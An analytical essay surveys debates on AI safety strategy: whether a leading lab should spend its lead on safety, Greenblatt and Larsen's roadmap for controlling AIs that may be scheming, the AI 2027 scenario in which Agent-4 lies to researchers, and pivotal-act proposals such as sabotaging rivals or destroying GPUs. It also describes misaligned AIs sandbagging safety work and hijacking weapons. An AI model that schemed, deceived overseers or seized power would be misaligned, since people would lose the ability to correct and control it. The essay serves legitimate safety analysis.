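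### When a front-runner can win outright

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which supplied much of the framework, asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depends on how the project's lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In past technology races, such as those for nuclear weapons and satellites, the nearest follower was typically a few months to a few years behind. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to copy the leader, and several projects will probably advance together. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

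The gap in ability can also grow while the lead in calendar time stays constant. Suppose a project is six months ahead when its AI begins to speed up its own research. Its rival will reach the same point six months later, but by then the leader may have made progress that would ordinarily take ten years. But followers can read published results, hire the leader's staff or steal its work, all of which are easier than making the discoveries themselves.

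Bostrom then asked whether a project with a decisive advantage would use it to form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The United States did not do this while it alone had nuclear weapons. People may hold back because they are satisfied with what they have, are unwilling to gamble it, object to the casualties, or doubt that the attempt would work. Leaders of large organizations also have to worry that their subordinates will turn on them. A superintelligence might have none of these reasons, so Bostrom thought one with a decisive advantage would probably use it. He was less sure that people who controlled such a system would.

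That uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety, because they need a leader willing to use its advantage against a reckless rival but for nothing else. Bostrom favored collaboration and did not recommend racing for a lead. He warned that competition would tempt projects to neglect safety.

### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the idea to countries in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries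 would become isolated, until they too were better off taking the offer than competing.

In this part of the essay, Amodei mainly wanted to keep autocracies from dominating the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, linked the lead much more directly to safety in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He expected automated AI researchers to compress about a decade of progress into a year or less. During that year, the people in charge would need to be able to pause to solve alignment problems as they appeared. He argued that a two-month lead would leave them no margin, so they would rush ahead for fear of China, whereas a two-year lead would let them use some of that time to work on safety.

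For this reason, Aschenbrenner considered security at the laboratories urgent. A company that fails to protect its algorithms and its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) gives its lead to whoever steals them. He predicted that the US government would eventually run the effort itself. In his view, once the US lead was clear, the government could offer China a share of the benefits in return for an agreement to limit dangerous uses and the spread of the technology.

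Barnett and Scher (2025), who both work at MIRI, examined this strategy in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* under the name "US National Project". They grant that a centralized project could apply safeguards consistently and keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. They rate its risk of misuse as low, but the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of locking in a bad political order as high. The project would have to keep its lead without provoking a war, align its systems, turn its technical advantage into a decisive one, and then prevent the people running it from seizing power. The lead helps with some of these tasks and makes others harder. For example, a rival has more reason to attack a project that is about to become unbeatable.

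The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against the national security interests of the United States. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so the first country to build it would also be the first to lose control. Amodei himself proposed a limit on how the coalition may use its power. According to The Decoder, the central demand of his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The coalition would have to enforce that limit on itself. A critic in Current Affairs called the strategy's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic.

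### What different amounts of delay might buy

Both essays leave open how much time is enough. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities by how much political will there is to slow down. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D has almost no support from the company's management, so a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and at 75% under a Plan E with practically no dedicated effort.

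Greenblatt later co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that recommends a version of Plan A. His co-author Eli Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if somebody attempted it from early 2029. The figures below come secondhand from Hamamoto (2026), *What Is AI 2040?* *AI 2040* also defines the plans a little differently from the earlier version, and its Plan B includes sabotage of Chinese AI projects.

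| Plan | Delay Greenblatt assumed in 2025 | Lifland's estimate of the takeoff | Lifland's chance of avoiding takeover by a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: international slowdown | About 10 years | About 6 years | 72% |
| B: US government widens and spends the lead | 1 to 3 years | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 2 to 9 months | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| D: race with a small safety effort | No set delay | About 1 year | 25% |

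Lifland measured the takeoff from the first AI that can fully automate coding to the first that could take over the world. His numbers are judgments with no data behind them, and he is "very much not confident" in the exact values, but they still show what he thinks a lead is for. The takeoff lasts only about five weeks longer under Plan C than under Plan D, yet his chance of avoiding a takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Five weeks can't plausibly account for all of that, so most of the gain must come from what a willing company does throughout the year, such as giving its safety researchers more computing power and acting on their warnings.

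His colleagues disagree widely about the same plan. According to Hamamoto, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo put the risk of a misaligned takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. They had worked together on one detailed scenario, so they presumably pictured similar events and probably disagree about how hard alignment is. A longer lead is worth most to people whose views fall between these, because a few weeks will be enough if alignment is easy and a year won't help much if it is hard enough.

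### How a company would spend its months

Greenblatt and Larsen also drafted instructions, which they describe as rough internal notes, for a responsible company in the Plan C position, with competitors 1 to 12 months behind. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* arranges the instructions into a sequence.

The company first prepares while its systems are still too weak to be a major threat. This period ends when AI makes the company's research staff about three times as productive. From then on, the company has to take seriously the possibility that its AIs are scheming, or pretending to be aligned while pursuing other goals. It therefore monitors and restricts them while trying to get as much useful safety research out of them as it can.

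The company keeps increasing its systems' capabilities until they could, if they were trustworthy, take over both AI research and the safety work that goes with it. It then stops there and spends most of its lead trying to make these AIs aligned and good at safety research. If it succeeds, it puts them in charge of further development. The AIs then design their own successors, handle outside threats and make the strategic decisions. The company should still have some of its lead left at this point, because the AIs will also need time to proceed carefully.

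Greenblatt and Larsen recommend pausing late because stronger AIs do more safety research per month, and because researchers learn more from studying a system that resembles the dangerous one. To pause late, the company has to reach that point safely, with AIs that it can control but doesn't trust. If its controls are likely to fail before then, it could pause sooner. But Greenblatt and Larsen think a company with a lead this short should probably accept some risk of losing control early on, because that leaves more time to make the handoff safe. A company with a very large lead could also pause earlier and still have enough time for the later work.

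The company should also use its AIs to gain more time. The AIs could develop ways to verify an international agreement, or show governments the dangers, which might persuade them to slow everyone down. They could also design weapons to extend the lead, though Greenblatt and Larsen note that misaligned AIs might hijack those weapons.

The handoff does not end the acute risk period, since competitors are still working on their own systems. According to the roadmap, the AIs might deal with competitors by giving them an alignment method with so little overhead that everyone adopts it, staying ahead of them indefinitely, persuading governments to regulate them, or sabotaging them. Sabotage is a pivotal act in the narrow sense, and it could go as far as the company taking over the world. So spending a lead on safety can postpone the question of a pivotal act but does not remove it. The company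 would face that question with better-aligned AIs, which Yudkowsky would agree is an improvement if the alignment is real. But Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome" of their own plan.

### The slowdown branch of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean, depicts such a sequence. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has automated most of its research with a system called Agent-4. A Chinese project that stole one of OpenBrain's earlier models is close behind. When researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to continue. In one branch of the story, the committee continues, and AI eventually kills everyone.

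In the other branch, the committee first cuts the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, forcing them to write to one another in English. The company brings in outside alignment researchers, who now have evidence they can read. The researchers catch Agent-4 in lies, and the company shuts it down and goes back to weaker systems. The company then gives up some capability to build a replacement that reasons in plain English, so that people can check its thinking. The researchers use what they learn to train a series of stronger and better-aligned successors.

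All of this takes time, but the US government makes up for some of it by transferring other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which can then slow down without falling behind. OpenBrain's aligned AI then becomes strong enough to negotiate with the Chinese AI, which is misaligned and betrays its makers to get a deal. The two countries end up with an AI built to enforce their treaty.

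Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares this branch to a Hail Mary pass, since it was written to turn out well to show that success was possible in theory. The order of decisions is still useful. OpenBrain finds the problem in time, its leaders believe the evidence, and it has an older system to fall back on. The branch also depends on the state to restore the lead, which no company could count on.

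*AI 2040* includes a less successful attempt. In its version of Plan C, as Hamamoto describes it, the president spends a year talking to companies and foreign governments. The talks with China fail because the United States won't allow Chinese inspectors into its data centers. The leading company then reluctantly pauses, just before it would have fully automated its research. The pause becomes harder to defend each week as competitors catch up. The companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move faster than China, and development resumes.

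### Can AI labor turn months into years?

Many hopes for a short pause depend on AI labor. If AIs think a hundred times as fast as people, each copy could do 25 years of thinking in three months, and a company could run a great many copies. Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt both expect AIs to do much of the safety research this way.

Kokotajlo thinks three months would be nowhere near enough. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he pointed out that an AI aware of its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to. Researchers can't use trial and error to fix a failure they can't see, however quickly they work. He also expects developers to change how they build AI several times on the way to superintelligence. If a few of those changes force the company to stop and repeat a long training run, the delays add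 up to more than a few months. Some safety measures may also slow development, much as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car.

People may also be slower than the AIs they supervise. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that a company that still doesn't trust its AIs would have to hold them back until human researchers had understood and checked the results. Smarter AIs would then produce more research without increasing the amount the company could use, because a few hundred tired people would still have to read the 25 years of thinking.

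This limit affects some kinds of work much more than others. AI labor should help a great deal with monitoring tools, because a team can quickly check whether a new one catches planted misbehavior. It is much harder to check an argument that a new training method will keep working in systems smarter than any that exist, and an AI could be wrong or lie about this without anyone noticing. Even so, Kokotajlo thinks that if developers first had a decade to produce honest AIs at the level of human researchers, a billion of them running at high speed might solve alignment in a few years. But he is describing Plan A, and a company with a nine-month lead would have to both produce the honest researchers and use them within those nine months.

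### Does the race use up what it was meant to buy?

Critics object that a developer has to give up safety to get ahead. It releases products sooner to pay for larger computers, assigns its best people to capabilities research and gets used to taking risks. Its rivals see this and speed up too, so the leader may bring the danger forward by more than its lead is worth. A six-month lead isn't worth having if getting it makes superintelligence arrive two years earlier, unless those six months are much more useful than the two years would have been.

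*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a related problem in which teams compete to build AI. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI turns out safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, for teams that don't mind losing to each other, to 1, for teams that consider losing as bad as a disaster.

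Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only when *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The highest level of safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is

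*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader can achieve a 30% chance of safety. A lead of 0.6 raises this to 60%, which supports the case for getting further ahead. But cutting enmity in half has the same effect. A government gains nothing if it doubles its lead in ways that also double its rival's enmity, as trade restrictions and sabotage could easily do. The model leaves out what the leader did to acquire its lead, so it can't be used to answer the critics' main charge.

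Supporters most often reply that the race will happen anyway, so a careful developer that holds back only lets a careless one go first. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* takes this view in its plan for a fictional company, Magma, whose only objective is to minimize the risk of a takeover, even if that means taking dangerous actions itself. It calls this "a dangerous plan for a dangerous world". The reply is sound if the careful company really is more careful and its entry doesn't speed up the others much, but every company in the race is likely to believe both things about itself.

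Another reply is that developers can gain a lead without going faster. Better security keeps rivals from stealing the leader's work, and export controls slow the growth of a rival's computing power. Neither requires the leader to neglect its safety research, though export controls may increase hostility.

The most interesting reply is that a pause uses up much less of the lead than its length suggests if followers depend on the leader. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Companies can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones and copy leaked algorithms, so followers that rely on these methods slow down when the leader stops producing new things to copy. The roadmap calls such a slowdown "basically free" when security is poor and China's progress comes mostly from leaks.

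The tight security Aschenbrenner recommends protects a lead, but it also forces rivals to develop their own methods, so they no longer slow down when the leader does. A leader that intends to pause might therefore do better with a close rival that relies on copying it than with a more distant one that doesn't. This depends on how much of a rival's progress comes from copying, which the leader would want to know before pausing.

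### A lead as a condition for pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It now relies more on publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

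The change follows from the argument for spending a lead. If a company is level with a careless rival, pausing may only change who builds the dangerous system, so it makes sense to pause only when there is a lead to spend. But the rule works poorly if everyone adopts it. When two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to stop, even if both have inadequate safeguards. A close race also gives each company the most reason to cut corners, so the rule releases companies from the commitment when the public would most want them to keep it. This makes Amodei's own call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down easier to understand, because a company bound by such a rule can stop more readily if its competitors stop too.

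A developer can pause without a lead. OpenAI paused training in September 2026, in the middle of a close race, but only for weeks. A year-long pause would be a much greater sacrifice.

Greenblatt and Larsen consider an alternative they call "self immolation", in which a responsible company stops advancing and lets its competitors overtake it. It would put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whoever took the lead. Its sacrifice would also warn governments, who would have more reason to believe a company that had given up so much. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that a chief executive would ever agree to this, and the new leader might ignore the research. But they think it quite plausible that people will look back on it as the obviously right choice.

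## The case for a change made by many actors

A company that uses its lead well still has rivals and must eventually decide what to do about them. Critch agrees that humanity has to change course substantially to become safe from AI, but he thinks the company should not plan to stop its rivals by itself. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he criticized plans to use an aligned AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. Two months later, he described an alternative in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

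Critch defines force as any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. A company could therefore use force without injuring anyone. Its AI might erase competitors' data or send tiny robots to destroy their chips. It might also flood the media with generated campaigns until the authorities shut the competitors down, or demonstrate a frightening weapon and then bargain.

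Critch had heard dozens of people argue for something like this. When he pressed them, some said they had been exaggerating, but at least a dozen meant it. He also wanted people to stop joking about it, since the jokes could badly frighten anyone who took them literally.

### What the intention does before the act

An institution that adopts such a plan years before it has the AI to carry it out needs staff who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, or who can at least tolerate colleagues who do. Critch expects these people to have trouble cooperating with other organizations in good faith, and expects those organizations to stop wanting to work with them.

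Critch thinks the distrust would also spread inside the institution. As the institution grows, its members no longer all know one another, some leave for competitors, and new hires bring their own opinions. Someone who merely questions the plan may look like someone who will betray it. He also considers a chief executive whose AI developers are willing to break into other companies for the greater good. One of those developers might have a different idea of the greater good and sneak out with a thumb drive to use an AGI against the company.

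If the team gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it at once, before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defense. People who joined to carry out one decisive act may find it hard to accept that the AI needs another six months of testing.

Rivals also react when departing staff tell them that the company is willing to destroy their property. They fear losing any say over the future and any chance to apply their own ideas about alignment. They may also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people. These fears make them more desperate to finish first. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this would count as an increase in enmity, which lowers the level of safety the leader can maintain without losing the race.

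Critch offers these as predictions and doesn't name an organization where they came true. The prediction about racing is probably the weakest, because AI companies already have plenty of other reasons to race. Critch observed that the leading laboratories did not seem to accept the case for pivotal acts, and they have raced anyway. His predictions about hiring and haste are more persuasive. For example, a project that selects people for their willingness to break other people's rules may have trouble getting them to follow the project's rules.

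One commenter thought the intention to act alone hardly mattered, because an organization with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would persuade its makers to take the best course, whether or not that meant acting alone. This reply fails because it assumes that alignment, the hardest part, is already done. Critch describes harms that begin while the company is still trying to align its AI, and haste and distrust make it less likely to succeed. For the reply to hold, rivals would also have to believe in advance that the AGI would give good advice and that its owners would take it.

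### Who has to stop the other projects?

Critch also thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act has a gap. As he reconstructs it, AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

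He accepts both premises, except that he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". This makes it easier to see that the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show at most that somebody has to stop the other projects. The first developer has to do it only if nobody else will.

Critch thinks others might. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. These outsiders could then help bring in regulation. The company would still contribute advice and infrastructure, but would not have to do all the work or make every judgment itself.

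Critch is right about the logic, but defenders of pivotal acts can supply the missing premise. One commenter pointed out that they picture a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organizations don't. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote, while agreeing with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action is harmful. The commenter later added that Critch's opponents were much more pessimistic about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions to act on it, not committing a fallacy.

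This reply succeeds because it shows that the disagreement depends on a forecast of whether governments will respond to evidence in time, not on logic alone. Critch's first post contains little that would change a pessimist's forecast. Another commenter suspected that most proponents would admit that a pivotal act is unlikely to work, but prefer it because they think regulation is even less likely to. To answer them, Critch would have to compare the two probabilities, but he lists only the drawbacks of pivotal acts.

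### An emergency switch and its owner

Critch thinks humanity should develop hardware-destroying technology that can quickly disable computers across a wide area, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse. People could use it if an AGI leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. He prefers this to explosives or mass manipulation, which would do far more collateral damage.

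He does object to AGI companies planning to build and use these devices. Invading other people's property is already dangerous when people plan it. If an AGI carries out the attack, or even just designs it, the AGI may also be deceptive or misaligned in a way its makers don't understand. A company that plans such an attack would also cause the fear and distrust he describes elsewhere in the post.

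Most people already accept a similar distinction. They want the police to be able to break down a door in an emergency, but would be alarmed if a shopkeeper trained his staff to break down competitors' doors. Likewise, someone can take runaway AI very seriously, and even want a forceful remedy, without wanting an AI company to control that remedy.

The off-switch proposal leaves open who should own the switch, since "humanity" has no army. If one country held it, others would see it as a weapon aimed at their data centers, and a nuclear power might treat its use as an act of war. Critch originally wrote of "legitimate" global regulatory efforts. A commenter objected that the word mixed up several complaints about an action, such as that it doesn't work or that an official hasn't approved it. Critch agreed and replaced the phrase with one about a broader base of consenting actors. Consent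 is a clearer standard than legitimacy but harder to meet, because the countries that most need an off switch may be the ones that don't consent to it.

### The AI immune system

In the second post, Critch distinguishes a pivotal outcome, a change in the world large enough to put humanity on a safer path, from how people achieve it. One institution could impose it through a pivotal act, or many could bring it about through a pivotal process.

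Critch's example is an "AI immune system". It would make the whole internet, including satellites and connected everyday devices, much more secure, and it would include a distributed network of pulse emitters that physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Building this system and imposing it on the world would be a pivotal act if a single institution did it all. It would be a pivotal process if several states and companies each did part of the work, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territories. Critch admits that the example needs many more details and asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the system would be enough to make the world safe.

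He thinks a process is safer because it can change the world piece by piece instead of all at once. He also thinks it is easier, despite the coordination it requires, because the participants don't alarm everyone else or have to hire people who think like villains. He does not predict that humanity will succeed.

Critch quotes and agrees with Yudkowsky's claim that there is no weak pivotal act. From it, Yudkowsky concludes that developers must solve alignment first, while Critch concludes that no single actor should attempt a pivotal act.

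### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, asking whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software to be unhackable, even by attacks on the physical chips. He also asked Critch to describe the world dictatorship that would run the emitters, including how it would monitor every computer and what it would do to countries that refused. He asked whether it would use drones to kill leaders who resisted, and how anyone could be sure it would stay friendly to its citizens. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He said a vague plan sounds less frightening, but nobody can tell whether it really is until its author fills in the details.

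This reply to the example succeeds. Yudkowsky goes too far in assuming a dictatorship, since governments could each run the emitters in their own territory under a treaty. But a country that stayed out could host a rogue AI, so the members would have to accept a gap in coverage or be ready to use force against that country. Critch's description doesn't mention this difficulty, which is much like the one a company would face if it set out to burn all GPUs.

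Other commenters tried to work out whether anyone could build the system. One who had spent a career on hardware and software thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the difficulty of security. Yudkowsky had mentioned Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells. The engineer said researchers had published dozens of versions in eight years, but nobody was known to have used one in a real attack. Rowhammer generally requires the target to run the attacker's code uninterrupted for some time. Engineers can make a satellite's computer close to unhackable by storing its program in memory that nobody can rewrite, refusing all outside code, and having three separate machines vote on every result.

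A system that watches for rogue AI can't block outside input in this way, because it has to read whatever traffic an AI sends. The engineer sketched a design to limit the damage. A cluster of computers would inspect the traffic, and each could send an isolated supervisor only short alerts in a fixed format and a regular signal to show that it was still working. A person would review every alert before the system took any action.

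Even with perfect security, the system would still have to recognize a rogue AI, and nobody in the discussion knew how to do that. The system will destroy innocent computers if its detector is too sensitive, and a rogue AI can get past without hacking anything if the detector isn't sensitive enough. Another commenter noted that the operators would have to keep updating the detector as AI improved, and that each update would give an attacker a new way in. The engineer suspected that a non-nuclear pulse emitter would in practice be a missile with a small explosive charge, and he asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia.

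This discussion is a good argument for Yudkowsky's demand for detail, because within a few comments a network of emitters had turned into an automated missile system with an unknown rate of false alarms. But the failure of one example, which Critch had called simplified, does not show that every pivotal process must fail. A commenter made the fairer request that Critch's side propose a specific process that wasn't just a placeholder. The advantages of involving many actors matter only if those actors could reach a good outcome. The usual story of a pivotal act at least makes clear why the world ends up safe, because nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI.

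The obvious candidate for a change made by many actors is the international halt that MIRI now advocates. Many states would stop work on the most dangerous AI, and no single state would impose the decision.

### Should people avoid the idea?

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes, but he did not want people to shun pivotal acts or those who say humanity needs one. He proposed that researchers look for acts that are less destructive than melting all GPUs and easier to align an AI to perform. If the best option they found was a process, he thought they should choose it.

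He gave several reasons not to limit the search to processes. He guessed that something fairly local and discrete would be necessary, and he didn't want to rule out options for a problem that already had so few. He also feared that a process would attract elaborate plans, with so many steps and participants that critics couldn't easily find the part that was supposed to save the world. He worried, too, that committees might slow down a project that would otherwise have worked.

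Bensinger pointed out that "safer" can mean less likely to *cause* a bad outcome or less likely to *be followed by* one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests, which reduced the harm that faulty tests could do but led to much more harm from the virus. Similarly, a careful AI project that adds partners and procedures is less likely to destroy the world itself, but a careless rival may do so first. In 2022, Bensinger favored slowing the whole field down, but he did not want to slow a careful project once it was building an AGI, because he expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless something prevented it.

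Another participant, much like the earlier critic of heroics, replied that the idea of a pivotal act already narrows people's thinking by leaving out small shifts that might together change the outcome, such as a program that persuaded a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. The participant also thought that people who consider doom very likely will accept riskier plans than people who are a little more hopeful. Bensinger answered that he saw a pivotal act as a specific key needed for a specific lock, not as a gamble.

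By the end, the other participant gave planned pivotal acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger thought that if the future is saved, the odds of a process saving it are about the same. Bensinger suggested that each side publicly treat the other's approach as worth evaluating.

Bensinger is right that people should discuss pivotal acts. Even someone who thinks humanity has only a 10% chance of needing one should want researchers to have studied the options calmly beforehand. But a researcher can study these acts without joining a company that plans to commit one, and most of the harms Critch predicts come from the company. Discussion alone could still do some harm, since policymakers may be reluctant to trust a field known for discussing sabotage. That risk seems worth taking for analysis, but much less so for slogans about melting chip factories.

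His argument about delay is harder to assess. It is persuasive if a careless rival is three months behind and nobody can stop it. If governments can hold the rival back as well, it is much less risky for a careful project to take time for consultation.

### Christiano's objection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), rejects the premise that one act has to be decisive. He lists three ways aligned AIs could shorten the acute risk period. They could advance alignment research, which would make the next systems safer. They could demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be. And they could use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, a hostile AI could earn less money and capture fewer computers if other AIs had already taken the easy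 profits and fixed the easy security holes.

None of these contributions has to save the world on its own. Christiano thinks the search for a single act that would do so leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI laboratories should do.

Christiano also objects to the power such an act would require. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret.

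Christiano compares the prospects of ordinary policy with those of a pivotal act, which Critch's posts don't do. He calls a ban on powerful AI a difficult policy problem, notes that the international coordination it needs has often failed even when the stakes were clear, and says that COVID-19 lowered his confidence in humanity's ability to rise to a challenge. Even so, he thinks ordinary policy is much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive. He argues that anyone who prefers a pivotal act must be extremely confident that policy will fail, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify that confidence.

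This is a better answer to the pessimists than Critch gave, although Yudkowsky thinks survival is so unlikely that policy could have a better chance than he estimates and still probably fail. If policy and pivotal acts are both nearly hopeless, the pessimists can still ask which has the better chance. Christiano's case against pivotal acts then rests on his judgment that laboratories would find it very hard to seize power.

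Christiano's hope for alignment research depends on AI improving gradually. He expects AIs to help researchers by generating ideas and finding flaws in them well before the AIs are catastrophically dangerous. By the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, he thinks they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check such work if the AI were trying to fool them. Christiano answers that in nearly every field, verifying a solution is much easier than producing one.

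Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* returned to both points. One thought that people might need months or years to understand a nanotechnology design well enough to be sure it would target only GPUs, and not people or the AI's own off switch. That is a bigger problem for a single huge intervention than for many small ones, which people can test separately. Another commenter credited Christiano with better predictions than Yudkowsky, but reported that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. A faster takeoff would leave less time for many small contributions to add up.

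### A thousand cuts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed this approach more fully in his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. He writes that to survive advanced AI, a civilization must be able to make new systems safe, judge how dangerous they are, and hold back development when necessary. He argues that AIs can help with all three. They could do alignment research, look for signs of rogue AI activity, forecast risks, and develop vaccines and other defenses. They could also help rival governments negotiate, or design tools to verify that each side is keeping its promises.

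Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, AIs help build more capable AIs, which then do the same work faster. In the other, AIs that are safe to use improve safety, which lets people safely use more capable AIs to improve it further. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. If AIs speed up capabilities research while people still do most of the safety research themselves, people will probably lose control, unless they can hold development back for a long time.

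Many people and AIs could contribute to the safety loop without any of them doing something dramatic. Carlsmith calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" and credits the point to Christiano and Critch. He is less enthusiastic than Christiano about using up free energy, and doubts that it is the best use of safety researchers' effort.

The plan works best in what he calls a sweet spot, where AIs are capable enough to radically improve safety but still cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Developers would try to reach this zone, stay in it as long as possible and do a lot of safety work there. Better precautions would widen the zone, and AIs could help develop them.

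Yudkowsky's claim that there is no weak pivotal act can be restated as saying that no such zone exists, at least for any AI whose help would be enough. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, because AIs may already be able to take over by the time they are useful enough. Developers might also pass through the zone too quickly to benefit from it, or be unable to tell good safety work from bad. Misaligned AIs could deliberately do poor work on safety while working well on everything else. He also says people are right to distrust a developer that races to the edge of disaster and promises to stop at the last moment.

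Carlsmith still thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labor before making a serious attempt to use it. He disagrees with MIRI's leaders, who as of early 2024 wanted humanity to stop trying to solve alignment at its present level of intelligence and to enhance human minds first. Enhancement would take a long time, so their plan would need a long halt to AI development, and he doubts the world will agree to one.

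In the comments, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, complained that Carlsmith's categories describe the current debate about AI more than future AIs. He also asked *whose* capabilities and *whose* safety Carlsmith meant. Each developer has its own most capable system and its own limit on what it can deploy safely, and humanity's survival depends on all the developers. Carlsmith replied that he had named several of these complications in an earlier essay and left them out to keep the model simple.

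Wentworth's question matters more for this strategy than for most. A careful company can stay in the sweet spot, but its research, however good, won't stop a careless company from leaving it. Some of the thousand cuts therefore have to be measures that restrain other developers. Carlsmith discusses such restraint in a later essay in the same series, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he notes that he now works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

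### Political ability and technical ability

A commenter on Critch's first post suggested that the more technical ability a plan for surviving AI has, the less political ability it needs, and vice versa. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler who controlled the whole world could order everyone to stop developing AI without any special technology. Neither case is realistic, so any real plan needs some of both.

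Critch preferred this to the either-or choice in the debate. He added that technical ability mostly helps people who act alone, while political ability mostly helps people who want to act together and respect one another's boundaries.

The trade-off also helps explain why Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act requires such a dangerous AI. In "AGI Ruin", he writes that developers can't solve the problem with ordinary means because they face opponents of roughly equal ability who don't want them to solve it. Part of the AI's power is needed to overcome those opponents. If the governments that control the chip factories agreed to close them, nobody would need nanotechnology to destroy the chips those factories would have made. Each government that agrees reduces what the AI has to do, and the commenter noted that people can align and test a weaker, less general AI more safely.

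Governments' ability to act can also change quickly. The commenter thought a shock could change politicians' priorities, but didn't expect it to make them wiser. During COVID-19, a vaccine maker could have won approval much faster if it had already met the regulators, built its factories and designed its emergency trials. People who want governments to restrain AI can prepare similarly by drafting treaties and developing inspection methods before anyone asks for them.

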